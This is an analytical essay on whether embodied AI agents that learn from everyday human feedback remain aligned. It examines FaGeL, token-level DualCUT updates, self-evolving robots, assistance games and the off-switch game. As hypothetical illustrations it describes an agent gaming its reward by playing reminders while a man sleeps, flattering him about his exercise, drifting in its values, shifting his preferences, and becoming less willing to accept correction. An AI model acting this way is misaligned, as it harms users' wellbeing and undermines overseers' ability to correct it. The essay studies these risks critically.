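# Whether embodied agents that learn from everyday human interaction stay aligned with human needs

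## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a robot or a home fitted with sensors and controls. Engineers usually train such a system before they install it and leave it unchanged afterwards. Some designers would rather let it keep learning from what the people around it do and say in everyday life, and they expect this to keep its behaviour in line with what those people need. Researchers call this match between behaviour and needs "alignment".

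Liu and Chen (2024) make a strong version of the claim in *FaGeL*. Their agent combines a large language model with sensors woven into clothing, sofas and carpets. They write that learning from large-scale, varied real-world data helps to optimise the agent's behaviour, "ensuring its values remain aligned with human needs and intentions". In their conclusion, they claim only that feedback improves the agent's ability to align. The stronger claim is the one to test, because an agent can get better at alignment on average and still be wrong about a particular person who lives with it.

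### How the agent learns

In a hypothetical example, an old man lives alone in a flat with an agent of this type. The agent has a microphone, has sensors in his armchair and bed, and controls the heating, the lights and a loudspeaker. His doctor wants him to walk every afternoon. The agent learns from him in a five-step cycle.

1. **Sense.** The chair registers that he has sat for three hours and that his pulse is slow.
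2. **Act.** The agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions (usually a trained neural network), takes in these readings and selects an action. The loudspeaker suggests a walk.
3. **Observe the person.** He groans, his pulse rises, and he stays where he is.
4. **Turn the observation into a training signal.** Software converts the groan and the pulse into a reward, the number that training tries to make large. Here it is low.
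5. **Update.** Training changes the policy so that low-reward actions become rarer. Next week the loudspeaker suggests fewer walks.

If he had pressed a thumbs-down button, he would have given explicit feedback, which is a judgement a person makes on purpose, such as a rating or a correction. The groan and the pulse are implicit feedback, which is a judgement that software infers from what a person does, says or shows physiologically. Liu and Chen favour implicit feedback because constant requests for ratings are laborious and interrupt daily life. Their agent learns from written summaries of the user's reactions, which serve the same purpose as a numerical reward.

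The steps run at very different speeds. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, separates a fast loop from a slow one. In the fast loop, the robot acts on a fixed policy within milliseconds to seconds. In the slow loop, experience changes the policy over hours to months. The old man will notice a cold room at once, but a bad update is harder to notice because it shows only in a pattern over many afternoons.

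### Three propositions in one claim

For this cycle to keep the agent aligned, three things have to hold:

- The agent's behaviour follows the signal.
- The signal follows what the person needs.
- The agent's own actions do not corrupt the signal.

Behaviour can depart from the signal because a policy is usually one network, so an update aimed at one habit may change others. Training that makes walk suggestions rarer might also make warnings about a pan left on the hob rarer, even though nobody objected to those warnings. After a year of small updates, the agent may favour quiet over safety. This is value drift, a gradual change over repeated updates in what an agent's behaviour favours. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "alignment drift" for a process that unfolds over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable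 anomaly in any single one. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) identifies two causes: training on self-produced data, which makes a model refuse unsafe requests less often, and stored experiences whose unsafe patterns override the original constraints.

Whether the signal follows what the person needs depends on the difference between intention, preference and need, which the phrase "needs and intentions" blurs. The old man's intention is what he is trying to do, such as reach the remote control. His preference is what he would choose, which is the armchair. His need is what his wellbeing requires, which is the walk. Groans and pulse rates are proxies, measurable signals that designers use in place of what matters, and they track his preference far better than his need.

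A proxy such as calm may work well for a long time, since a man who is cold or in pain is seldom calm. But an agent trained hard to keep him calm may keep the room warm and the lights low and play one film after another, until his pulse is steady and his legs are weak. This is proxy optimisation, which means raising the proxy so far that it stops tracking what matters. Suppose the designers respond by rewarding every reminder that draws no complaint, and the agent learns to play the reminders while he sleeps. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward by a route the designers did not want. If he asks whether he has walked enough this week and the agent says yes because that answer pleases him, the fault is sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them at the cost of truth or their interests.

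The agent can also distort its own evidence through a feedback loop, in which its actions change the data it is later trained on. For example, it dims the lights at three, the man dozes off, the log records that he dozes at three, and the next version of the policy dims the lights at half past two. The agent can change his preferences as well. After a winter in the armchair, walking hurts, and he now sincerely prefers to sit. This is an induced preference shift, a change in a person's preferences caused by the agent's behaviour. Asking him would not reveal the shift, because he would honestly report a preference that the agent had helped to form.

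Separating the propositions makes it easier to see what an experiment can establish. For example, a video game in which the only goal is a high score can test whether behaviour follows the signal, but not whether the signal follows a need, because the score is both the signal and the need.

### The case for agents that keep learning

An agent whose behaviour is fixed at the factory can also fail its user, because people's needs change. The old man may go deaf, recover from a hip operation or take in a grandchild, and a policy that suited him in January may be wrong by June. Nguyen and colleagues list shifting user needs among the changes that make a robot perform worse if it cannot adapt, alongside new objects, worn hardware and outdated knowledge. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent should not remain static because social expectations of it also evolve. Even a clear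 instruction can become outdated. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for interaction between people and agents, gives the example of a traveller's 100-dollar trade-off over airports, where the agent ought to ask whether the choice should apply to future trips.

The wider alignment literature has moved the same way. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) faults some existing research for treating values as static or singular. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 172 papers to define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. It adds that agents may shape how human values develop as well as act on them.

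All this is a strong argument against freezing an agent and never updating it. It is a weaker argument for having the agent learn from daily behaviour, because a technician who checked in with the old man and his doctor every few months would also keep it up to date.

In *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious objection to frozen agents. They call today's embodied agents stagnant, because their abilities are fixed at one point in time, and generic, because they are trained on bulk data that is not specific to any home or workplace. They argue that people around such an agent will do all the adapting and that, with wide adoption, habits and workflows will converge on whatever suits the machine, which they call "steamrolling". Their evidence for this comes from text, mainly an estimate that 35 per cent of computer-science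 abstracts now read in the style of a language model, so the claim that robots would do the same to households is a prediction.

They formally define their alternative, an agent that "co-exists" with its user. Let *Q* be the quality of the whole system of agent, person and surroundings, as judged by one of its members. The agent co-exists if, after some long enough time, both the person and the agent judge *Q* to be at least as high with the agent present as without it. This long-run test is a much better way to judge whether needs are met than a groan is. But by then, years with the agent have changed the person judging, and the definition has no way to correct for that.

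Kuehn and colleagues would probably not want one. They reject the assumption that people know their preferences in advance, and hold that human goals form through interacting with the agent. If they are right, the old man has no goals formed without the agent's influence for the sensors to detect, and the question about corruption becomes which influences on him are acceptable. Kuehn and colleagues concede that malicious users could manipulate agents and that agents could manipulate users.

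Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) come closest to Liu and Chen's position. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, they argue that learning by interaction makes alignment simpler. A language model takes its values from a large body of text that engineers must collect, edit and check for bias. An agent that learns by acting gathers its own data, so engineers can work on its goals, and adjusting a goal is easier than curating a dataset. People already have an intuition for this from raising children and training pets. Paolo and colleagues do not claim that the approach fully resolves the problem, and they expect such agents to need oversight.

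That argument depends on stating the right goal being the easy part, and Paolo and colleagues' own example suggests that it isn't. They consider social-media recommenders the existing systems nearest to embodiment. These recommenders learn almost entirely from what users do, and their goal is engagement, which follows from the advertising business. Paolo and colleagues acknowledge that such systems can perpetuate addictive behaviour. Engineers had little difficulty specifying engagement as a goal, but it differed from what users needed. Paolo and colleagues also observe that a deployed recommender affects the data for its next round of training, which is the household feedback loop on a larger scale.

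David Silver and Richard Sutton, two researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward), have proposed a way to correct a badly chosen goal while the agent is running. The critical post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes their two-level plan. At the lower level, the agent maximises signals from the world, such as a student's results in a Spanish exam. At the upper level, users' reported satisfaction adjusts which signals count and how much, so that the reward function changes to correct any misalignment that comes to light. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also suggest that agents in continuous contact with the real world could learn to recognise unintended consequences.

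In the old man's flat, the upper level would work well for mistakes that he notices and minds. If he complained of stiffness, it might replace a calm pulse with daily steps as the signal. But it would not correct a decline that he found comfortable, because he would report being satisfied.

Other versions of the idea are more tentative. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) suggests that continuous interaction with people could give embodied systems "more naturally aligned representations". *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests that robust alignment might emerge only in something that lives with bodily constraints, including mortality.

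### Self-evolving embodied AI

The furthest extension of learning on the job is the self-evolving agent, which updates its own weights, memory, tools or tasks after deployment. Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, define the embodied variety as an agent that operates in a changing body and a changing environment through five software components and one hardware component, all of which evolve together. They illustrate the components with a home robot that someone has asked to make tea:

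| Component | In the tea-making robot |
|---|---|
| Memory self-updating | recalls and revises the user's tastes, the place of objects and past failures |
| Task self-switching | breaks the request into sub-tasks, such as finding the kettle |
| Environment self-prediction | estimates whether opening a cabinet will reveal the cup |
| Embodiment self-adaptation | adjusts its control software to the limits of its own body |
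| Model self-evolution | refines its policy and reasoning from feedback and failures |
| Physical embodiment evolution | exchanges a gripper or a sensor when software changes do not suffice |

For Feng and colleagues, an adaptive agent changes its behaviour within a given system, whereas a self-evolving one changes the system that produces the behaviour, including the criteria it uses to evaluate itself. In the old man's flat, an adaptive agent would suggest fewer walks, while a self-evolving one could drop walking from its list of tasks or stop counting his fitness as a measure of success.

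They also specify how such an agent should choose its next software and hardware updates. It should maximise expected performance minus the cost of the updates, while keeping risk below a limit ε, total cost within a budget β and the hardware within a safe set. A verifier checks these conditions before the change takes effect. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar objective for humanoid robots, which adds up task utility over the robot's life and subtracts penalties for changing faster than anyone can verify and for losing earlier skills. Neither formula has a separate term for what the user needs, so the need would have to enter through the measure of performance or of risk. Both formulas therefore depend on someone having found a signal that follows the need.

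Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system implements the full scheme, which they describe as a vision, with current work as partial building blocks. They rate memory updating as fairly feasible and task self-switching as harder. The main bottlenecks they name for self-switching include goal drift, unsafe task generation and the lack of stable constraints on when an agent may change its own task. They find that model self-evolution, the least mature component, lacks sufficient theoretical guarantees of safety and alignment. Their remedies, which would be unnecessary if continued interaction ensured alignment by itself, include logs of every change, rollback to a safe earlier version and human approval for high-risk changes.

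Robots in use are even further behind. Nguyen and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if it lasts, comes from the robot's own experience or from human feedback, and involves some initiative by the robot. They report that most humanoids stop learning once deployed, that no benchmark exists for self-evolving humanoids, and that current systems have no explicit rule against losing safety-critical abilities during an update.

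*Learning to Live* (AgiBot Yuanzheng Research Team, 2026) describes a recent, partial version of such an agent. The robot, made by AgiBot, stores selected observations and builds new tools from them, adding a tool to its repertoire only after validation. To show the whole system at work, the team replayed 24 hours of video from one robot and had the system answer everyday questions about people, objects and activities. This tested the system's memory but not its alignment. In one illustration that does bear on alignment, the robot notices that a person keeps taking snacks, offers help at a later encounter, and fetches a snack once the person agrees. The habit and the consent are good evidence of what the person likes, but they don't show whether the snack meets the person's needs, since a doctor might have advised against it.

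## The smart-fabric agent for which the claim was made

Liu and Chen made their claim about FaGeL, an agent that senses, acts and updates almost entirely through language. It works from a description in words of its sensor readings, and comments drive its updates.

### From fabric to feedback

Liu and Chen illustrate the whole process with one person who has slept badly. Sensors in fabric the person wears collect heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, body temperature and sleeping posture. A describer, a program that writes text from data, then summarises the night. It is early on a Monday, and the person has tossed and turned and slept only six hours, less than the recommended seven to nine. Their heart rate ranged from 70 to 95 beats per minute, and the bedroom was slightly too warm.

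The word "restlessness" in this summary is an interpretation of the movements, not a measurement. The language model then plans from the summary and the user's history. If the describer mistook pain for restlessness, the model would plan for a restless person.

The model then proposes tasks without being asked, which Liu and Chen call task mining. It does so in six roles: life assistant, health consultant, psychological counsellor, nutritionist, educational consultant and fitness coach. For the bad sleeper, the life assistant suggests a cooler room and the health consultant suggests a short nap. FaGeL then converts suggestions into device commands that set the bedroom to 20 degrees, dim the light, play a message about power naps, put a reminder about screens on the user's phone and set an alarm for a walk at 06:30. The reminder and the alarm are meant to change what the person does, so they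 carry more risk than the thermostat command, which changes the room, of pushing someone in a direction they would not have chosen.

Finally, the agent receives feedback as two text summaries, one positive and one negative. The user can write them, or a language model can draft them from the user's reactions. Only the model-drafted summaries are implicit feedback, although Liu and Chen call both versions implicit. A user who writes that a suggestion was impractical is giving explicit feedback in a different format. The quality of the model-drafted summaries depends on whether the model correctly interprets reactions such as a sigh or a raised pulse.

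### How DualCUT turns a comment into an update

The training rule, DualCUT, works on tokens, the words and parts of words from which a language model builds its text. It extends an earlier method called CUT, short for contrastive unlikelihood training, which Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Reasons to Reject?*

CUT uses criticism to locate the faulty tokens in a model's answer. For example, a model might write an answer with a capitalisation mistake. Engineers show the model the same answer again, preceded by a criticism that mentions the mistake, and measure the probability it assigns to each token. The faulty token gets a high probability because the criticism has prepared the model for it. When they replace the criticism with fake praise, that probability drops sharply. Tokens whose probability changes a lot after this swap are probably the ones the criticism was about. Training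 makes the model less likely to produce those tokens and leaves the rest of the answer alone.

The method works well for making behaviour follow written comments. Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 1,317 judgements, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from about 2 per cent to 61 per cent. But GPT-4 judged the answers, so the result shows improvement by another language model's standard.

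DualCUT uses genuine praise as well as genuine criticism, and adds a comparison with no feedback at all. For every token in a suggested task, it obtains three probabilities:

- *p*₋, the probability when the model has seen the negative feedback;
- *p*₊, the probability when it has seen the positive feedback;
- *p*₀, the probability when it has seen neither.

The rule marks a token as wrong if negative feedback makes it clearly more likely, and as right if positive feedback does. Two thresholds set how large the difference must be. Each marked token then gets a weight in the loss, the number that training tries to minimize. The update makes wrong tokens less likely and right tokens more likely, with a stronger effect on tokens that have larger weights.

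For example, take the token "screens" in the suggestion to avoid screens before bed. Let *p*₋ be 0.30, *p*₊ be 0.05 and *p*₀ be 0.10, and let both thresholds be 1.2. A scaling factor, α, is 1. These numbers and settings are inventions for the example and do not come from Liu and Chen's experiments. The token is six times as likely under negative feedback as under positive feedback, and three times as likely as under none. Both ratios exceed 1.2, so the rule marks the token as wrong. Its weight is

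α × *p*₋ / (*p*₋ + *p*₊) = 1 × 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 0.86.

If the three probabilities had instead been 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10, neither ratio would have reached 1.2 and the token would have stayed unmarked.

This is more precise than a single score for the whole answer, so a user who likes five suggestions and dislikes one should be able to keep the five. Liu and Chen also draw saliency maps, which colour each token by how strongly the update will act on it. In one example, set among friends talking in a dimly lit living room, the user likes the agent's quieter playlist but dislikes its proposal for a storytelling game. The map shows the update favouring the words about the playlist and suppressing those about the game. An engineer could use such a map to catch an update that was about to suppress the wrong thing, such as a warning about a gas leak.

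But the map doesn't show whether the user's complaint was a good guide to the user's needs. All three probabilities are a language model's estimates of what text will follow a certain comment. The calculation doesn't include hours of sleep or blood pressure. The weight would still be 0.86 if the advice about screens was excellent and the user just disliked it.

The best evidence for a related method comes from mathematics, where this problem doesn't arise. *Natural Language Fine-Tuning* (2024), on which Liu and Chen also worked, reports over 60 per cent accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems after training on only 50 examples. It also mentions earlier success with a simplified version in human-computer collaboration, probably a reference to FaGeL. The method needs labelled answers because it compares them with the model's output to find the tokens to change. Mathematics problems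 have such answers, but for a person's evening there is only the person's comment, which may not agree with what a doctor would say.

### The evidence from generated tasks and a cooking game

Liu and Chen had the system generate 1,000 tasks for 120 scenarios and plotted them with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together. Tasks for the same kind of living environment formed clusters, which suggests that the model fits its proposals to the setting. The plot cannot show whether people would welcome those proposals or whether carrying them out would be wise.

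The researchers also asked users to rate tasks and used the ratings to pair preferred tasks with rejected ones. They used these pairs to tune Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred text more likely relative to rejected text. FaGeL's starting point therefore depends on explicit ratings, even though its later updates are supposed to work without them. The tuning gives the agent a reasonable first idea of what people like, but it does not test whether continued learning keeps the agent aligned.

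The main quantitative test took place in Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game for two players. The players put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fill a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Each game lasts 400 time steps. Liu and Chen used a layout called Cramped Room, where the players easily get in each other's way. FaGeL controlled one cook, and a scripted "greedy" program that comes with the platform controlled the other.

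Their point of comparison was ProAgent, a language-model agent that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *ProAgent*. Before each move, it writes an analysis of the kitchen and a guess about its partner's intention, then corrects the guess after seeing what the partner did. It does this without changing the weights of its language model. In the Cramped Room layout, the full agent scored 204, compared with 184 without the guess and 100 without either the guess or the analysis.

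FaGeL adds the weight changes. A component called the reflector compares successive game states and looks for errors in the agent's earlier reasoning, and another, the annotator, comments on them. DualCUT then updates the model every 1,000 time steps, or two and a half games. Over 10 games, FaGeL scored 11.3 per cent higher than ProAgent, and the time it needed per soup fell as it observed more.

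That is a gain of about one soup per game at most. In Zhang and colleagues' original tests, ProAgent averaged 197.3 points in this layout as the first cook, so an 11.3 per cent gain would be 22 points. But those tests used GPT-4, and FaGeL runs on a much smaller model. In *CausalPlan*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2025) ran ProAgent's method on Llama-3-8B in the same layout, and it averaged 110.7 points. An 11.3 per cent gain on that score would be less than 13 points, or under two-thirds of a soup.

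In the *CausalPlan* runs, scores also depended on the partner. The agent averaged 66.7 points with one partner and 180.0 with another, a gap about nine times as large as a 13-point gain. Scores varied with the same partner too, with standard deviations between 11.5 and 75.7 across three runs. These figures are only a rough guide, because none of the partners was FaGeL's greedy program, which may be steadier. But if single games in Liu and Chen's test had a standard deviation of even 20 points, the difference between two ten-game averages would have a standard error of about 9 points. A gain of 13 points would then be suggestive and a gain of 22 fairly convincing.

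Liu and Chen could have used a broader test. Zhang and colleagues paired ProAgent with five kinds of AI partner in five layouts, and with models trained to imitate human players. As first cook, ProAgent averaged 228.7 points in the easiest layout and 49.7 in the hardest. Because Liu and Chen tested only one partner in one layout, they can show that their updates helped in that kitchen, but they can show little about other kitchens.

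Even a perfect result in all five layouts would leave most of the alignment claim untested, because the game's score is both the training signal and the need the agent is supposed to meet. No person took part, and the comments that drove the updates came from the system's own reflection. The result modestly supports the claim that FaGeL's behaviour follows its training signal.

### The sleeper who liked videos

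The sleep case is much closer to the claim because it involves a user with habits, health readings and opinions about advice. After FaGeL carried out its tasks, the user commented on them and the agent revised its list.

| Role | First suggestion | User's comment | Revised suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life assistant | Cool the bedroom | Helped with sleep | Unchanged |
| Health consultant | Nap for 20 to 30 minutes | Restored energy | Nap for 20 to 30 minutes |
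| Fitness coach | Lighter exercise | Just what was needed | Unchanged |
| Psychological counsellor | Track heart rate with an app and breathe deeply | Intrusive and stressful | Calming music or guided imagery |
| Nutritionist | Avoid screens and strenuous activity before bed | Impractical, since videos help the user unwind | Blue-light filters and relaxing content |
| Educational consultant | Regular bedtime, less screen time, relaxation | No separate comment | Regular bedtime and relaxation that suits the user |

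Liu and Chen present the revision as an example of how FaGeL aligns with a user's needs. They may well be right about the heart-rate app. If tracking makes someone anxious, it probably worsens their sleep, and music is a sensible replacement. The user's preference was good evidence of the need in this case.

The advice about screens is harder to judge. The user didn't dispute that screens harm sleep, and said only that giving them up would be impractical. In its new text, the agent suggested blue-light filters and relaxing content, citing the user's habit of unwinding with videos. The agent clearly followed a preference, but the case study doesn't include the facts needed to tell whether it also served the need for sleep.

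It is unclear how much the videos harmed this user's sleep. A filter might solve most of the problem if the cause was bright blue light, but it would do nothing if the user was staying up for one more episode, and "relaxing content" might then make the evening longer. It is also unclear whether the user would have followed the original advice. If not, a weaker rule that they kept could have left them better rested. This is the best defence of what FaGeL did, and it means that giving way to a preference isn't always a failure to serve a need.

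The revision also removed advice that the user had not complained about. The nutritionist's original advice covered strenuous activity before bed as well as screens, and the new version mentions neither. The educational consultant's recommendation of less screen time also disappeared, though the user never commented on it separately. Token-level training should prevent this kind of side effect, but one rewritten list can't show whether the update caused these losses, because language models often vary their wording by chance. Liu and Chen could have tested this by generating the list many times before and after the update and counting how often each piece of health advice appeared.

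The case study includes no reading from a later night. Its only outcome is the user's report that the cooler room "significantly helped me sleep better", and that comment came before the revision. FaGeL also accepts feedback drafted by a language model, so the comment could be a person's considered view or a language model's simulation of one, and these would be very different evidence.

FaGeL's own sensors could have provided a better test. Before the trial, the user and a doctor would agree on what counts as an improvement, such as more sleep, fewer awakenings and greater alertness the next afternoon. Each week for twelve weeks, a random draw would then assign the user one of three conditions: no screens in the hour before bed, videos with a blue-light filter, or no advice about screens. The bed would record sleep and the phone would record screen use.

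The comparison should include the weeks in which the user ignored the instruction, because it is meant to measure the effect of giving the advice, not of following it perfectly. If the user slept longest in the no-screen weeks, and no better in the filter weeks than in weeks without advice, then the agent had sacrificed a need to satisfy a preference. If the user slept at least as well in the filter weeks as in the no-screen weeks, the compromise had served both. The user might also decide from the results that an hour of videos is worth losing twenty minutes of sleep. That preference would be much better informed than a complaint the morning after a bad night, and a good agent should probably respect it.

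### What Liu and Chen did not test

Liu and Chen write that FaGeL "continuously evolves its value system" through indirect feedback, but they never measure that value system. A simple measure would be a fixed set of situations in which comfort and wellbeing conflict, such as when a user resents reminders to take medicine or wants to silence a smoke alarm during a film. Researchers would test the agent on these before its first update and again after every tenth update. If the agent stopped giving warnings as the updates accumulated, that would be direct evidence of value drift, which soup delivery times would not reveal.

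The study also includes no long trial with people. Its longest records of learning come from the cooking game, which has an update every 1,000 time steps. A household produces feedback much more slowly, and its members fall ill, have visitors and change their minds. Liu and Chen leave more complex and dynamic environments to future work, and this is a reason to read their claim about lasting alignment as a hope for the system.

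They also did not test whether the agent changed users' preferences, for example by giving someone a growing taste for evening videos after a month of suggestions for relaxing content. Researchers can't tell from a single round of feedback from one user whether an agent has learned a preference or strengthened it. To find out, they would have to give some households the learning agent and others a version that doesn't learn, then compare how people's habits and wishes changed.

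### Later work

No one appears to have independently replicated FaGeL. The survey *Towards general embodied intelligence* (August 2026) still cites it as a preprint, so it may not have gone through peer review.

The closest follow-up is a fabric system in *Meta Fiberverse* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Liu and Chen both worked on. It combines a two-metre by one-metre bed cover, which has a grid of pressure and temperature sensors, with clothing that records the heart's electrical activity. The team collected 36,000 labelled pressure readings from several people lying on their back, left side or right side. Using pressure alone, the system identified the position correctly more than 83 per cent of the time, and its accuracy improved when it also used readings of breathing or heart activity.

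These results make the sensing half of FaGeL more credible, but the follow-up does not develop the half that bears on values. Wang and colleagues keep the language model fixed. Reinforcement learning controls only a scheduler, which decides how much sensor data to send and how far to compress it. Its reward is a weighted sum of two terms:

*r* = λ × average of 1 / (1 + delay) + (1 − λ) × average of accuracy / maximum accuracy.

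Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between speed and accuracy. The formula includes neither the user's approval nor the user's health.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their system cannot capture emotional cues, intent or social context. This is a more serious limit than an occasional mistake about posture for an agent that is supposed to learn from unspoken reactions. For example, the system could detect that someone in bed is lying on their left side, but not whether they groaned at the agent's suggestion or because of a sore hip.

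## Theory of learning needs from behaviour

An agent that hears a person groan has to infer whether the cause is a bad suggestion or a sore hip, because it observes only the behaviour. The strongest theoretical case for learning from people starts from this problem of inference and treats each reaction as evidence about a goal that the agent doesn't know, instead of as a score to raise.

### Assistance games

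Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set this out as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, *s*, and a set of actions for each player, *a*ᴴ for the person and *a*ᴿ for the robot;
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and both actions;
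- a parameter θ, which describes what the person cares about and which only the person knows;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players receive;
- a starting probability for each state and each value of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The robot keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible value of θ, and revises it whenever the person acts. If the old man turns up the heating, values of θ that favour warmth become more probable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot can discard the rest of the history.

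An agent in an assistance game is an improvement on one that maximises the signal itself. It would gain nothing by playing reminders while the man sleeps, because its reward depends on θ and his silence while asleep is no evidence about θ.

The theory gives less support to learning from ordinary daily life. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who acts as if the robot weren't there is generally a poor teacher. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot can conclude only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a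 robot that understands she is signalling a θ near 0.5 makes 50 of each, worth 50.

People at home are mostly not teaching, so the result favours an agent that asks questions and watches deliberate demonstrations over one that only observes. The person also has to know how the robot will interpret the hint. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), as in earlier work, both players know the robot's starting belief, so the person can calculate what the robot will infer. Few people could make that calculation in an ordinary home.

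Computing power is becoming less of an obstacle. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used small grid worlds with about ten or fewer possible values of θ, whereas its environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. Households with several members pose a different problem, because people who want different things may have reason to mislead a robot that serves them all, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). For example, a grandchild who wants the television on could exaggerate how much he enjoys it.

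### Why uncertainty makes an agent accept correction

The main safety argument for assistance games is that an agent unsure of its goal has a reason to let people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot three options. It can carry out an action worth *U* to the person, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

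Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value, and E is the average over the robot's belief.

Suppose the agent plans to cool the old man's bedroom to 16 degrees. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that this is worth +10 to him and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. If he always judges correctly, he will permit the good change and stop the bad one, so waiting for his decision is worth 7 on average and Δ is 3.

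If the person judges correctly only with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10*q* − 3, which is better than acting at once only when *q* is above 0.7. If the agent were 95 per cent sure, the person would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time for waiting to be better. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the agent has a reason to wait only if the person's chance of being right is higher than the agent's own confidence.

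Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a belief with a bell-shaped distribution, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction).

π′ measures how much more often the person permits an action as its value rises. The agent's deference therefore grows with its uncertainty and with the quality of the person's decisions. The paper accepts that an agent sometimes shouldn't defer, and gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

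As an agent keeps learning, each month of data shrinks σ² and, with it, the agent's incentive to accept correction. This is harmless if the agent is converging on the truth, but if its model of the person is wrong, it becomes confident in a mistake and sees less and less reason to let him correct it. Worse, an agent that has recorded a hundred late nights might put him in the same class as the toddler.

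Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left wrong models to future work. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that estimates a person's utilities from the preferences they communicate. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the proof doesn't show that uncertainty is enough. Designers could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

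### Noise, bias and habit

Everything so far depends on a correct model of how behaviour relates to reward. The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person picks option *c* is proportional to exp(β × E[*U*(*c*)]). Under this model, people usually choose what is better for them, and they make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. When β is 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

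If this formula is right and people can see everything that matters, an unlimited number of their comparisons between courses of events would reveal the value of each one up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier proof of this.

Suppose the video-watcher from FaGeL's sleep case starts another episode on 90 nights out of 100. With β set to 1, the formula implies that the episode is better than bed by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 units. But if habit adds 3 units to the tendency to choose the episode without making it any more worthwhile, the true difference is −0.8, and bed is better. Both accounts predict 90 nights out of 100, so observing more nights cannot show which is right.

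The example separates two kinds of error, noise and bias. Noise varies from one observation to the next and averages out. After 100 nights, the agent knows the true rate to within about 3 percentage points, and after 10,000 nights to within about 0.3. Bias pushes every observation the same way, so more nights give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A short-sighted choice, such as watching an episode now and having a bad Tuesday as a result, is biased if the agent treats it as the person's judgement of whether the episode was worth the bad Tuesday.

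In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider ways to account for human biases when an agent infers preferences from behaviour. Designers can build in known biases, but they may miss some. The agent can instead learn biases and preferences together, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that even favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

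Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer resource rationality, which explains many mistakes as a sensible use of limited time and attention, and habit as a way to avoid the effort of planning. An agent built on it would give more weight to decisions that someone had thought about for longer, such as a plan made over breakfast rather than a click at midnight. This is probably the best of the three approaches for a home. But it is still an assumption that designers bring to the data, and a person can think carefully about sleep and still be wrong.

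### Feedback that depends on what the agent did before

Deliberate feedback has a less obvious bias, which is that people compare the agent with how it behaved last time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each worker that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and the dog behaved that way for two rounds. In the final round every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50.

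| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the same first step |
|---|---|
| Bad: walked through green | 9.8 |
| Alright: avoided green by a long route | −18.3 |
| Good: took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People who had seen worse praised the same step that everyone else criticized. An agent that treats ratings as fixed rewards would misjudge the step's value in at least one of these cases.

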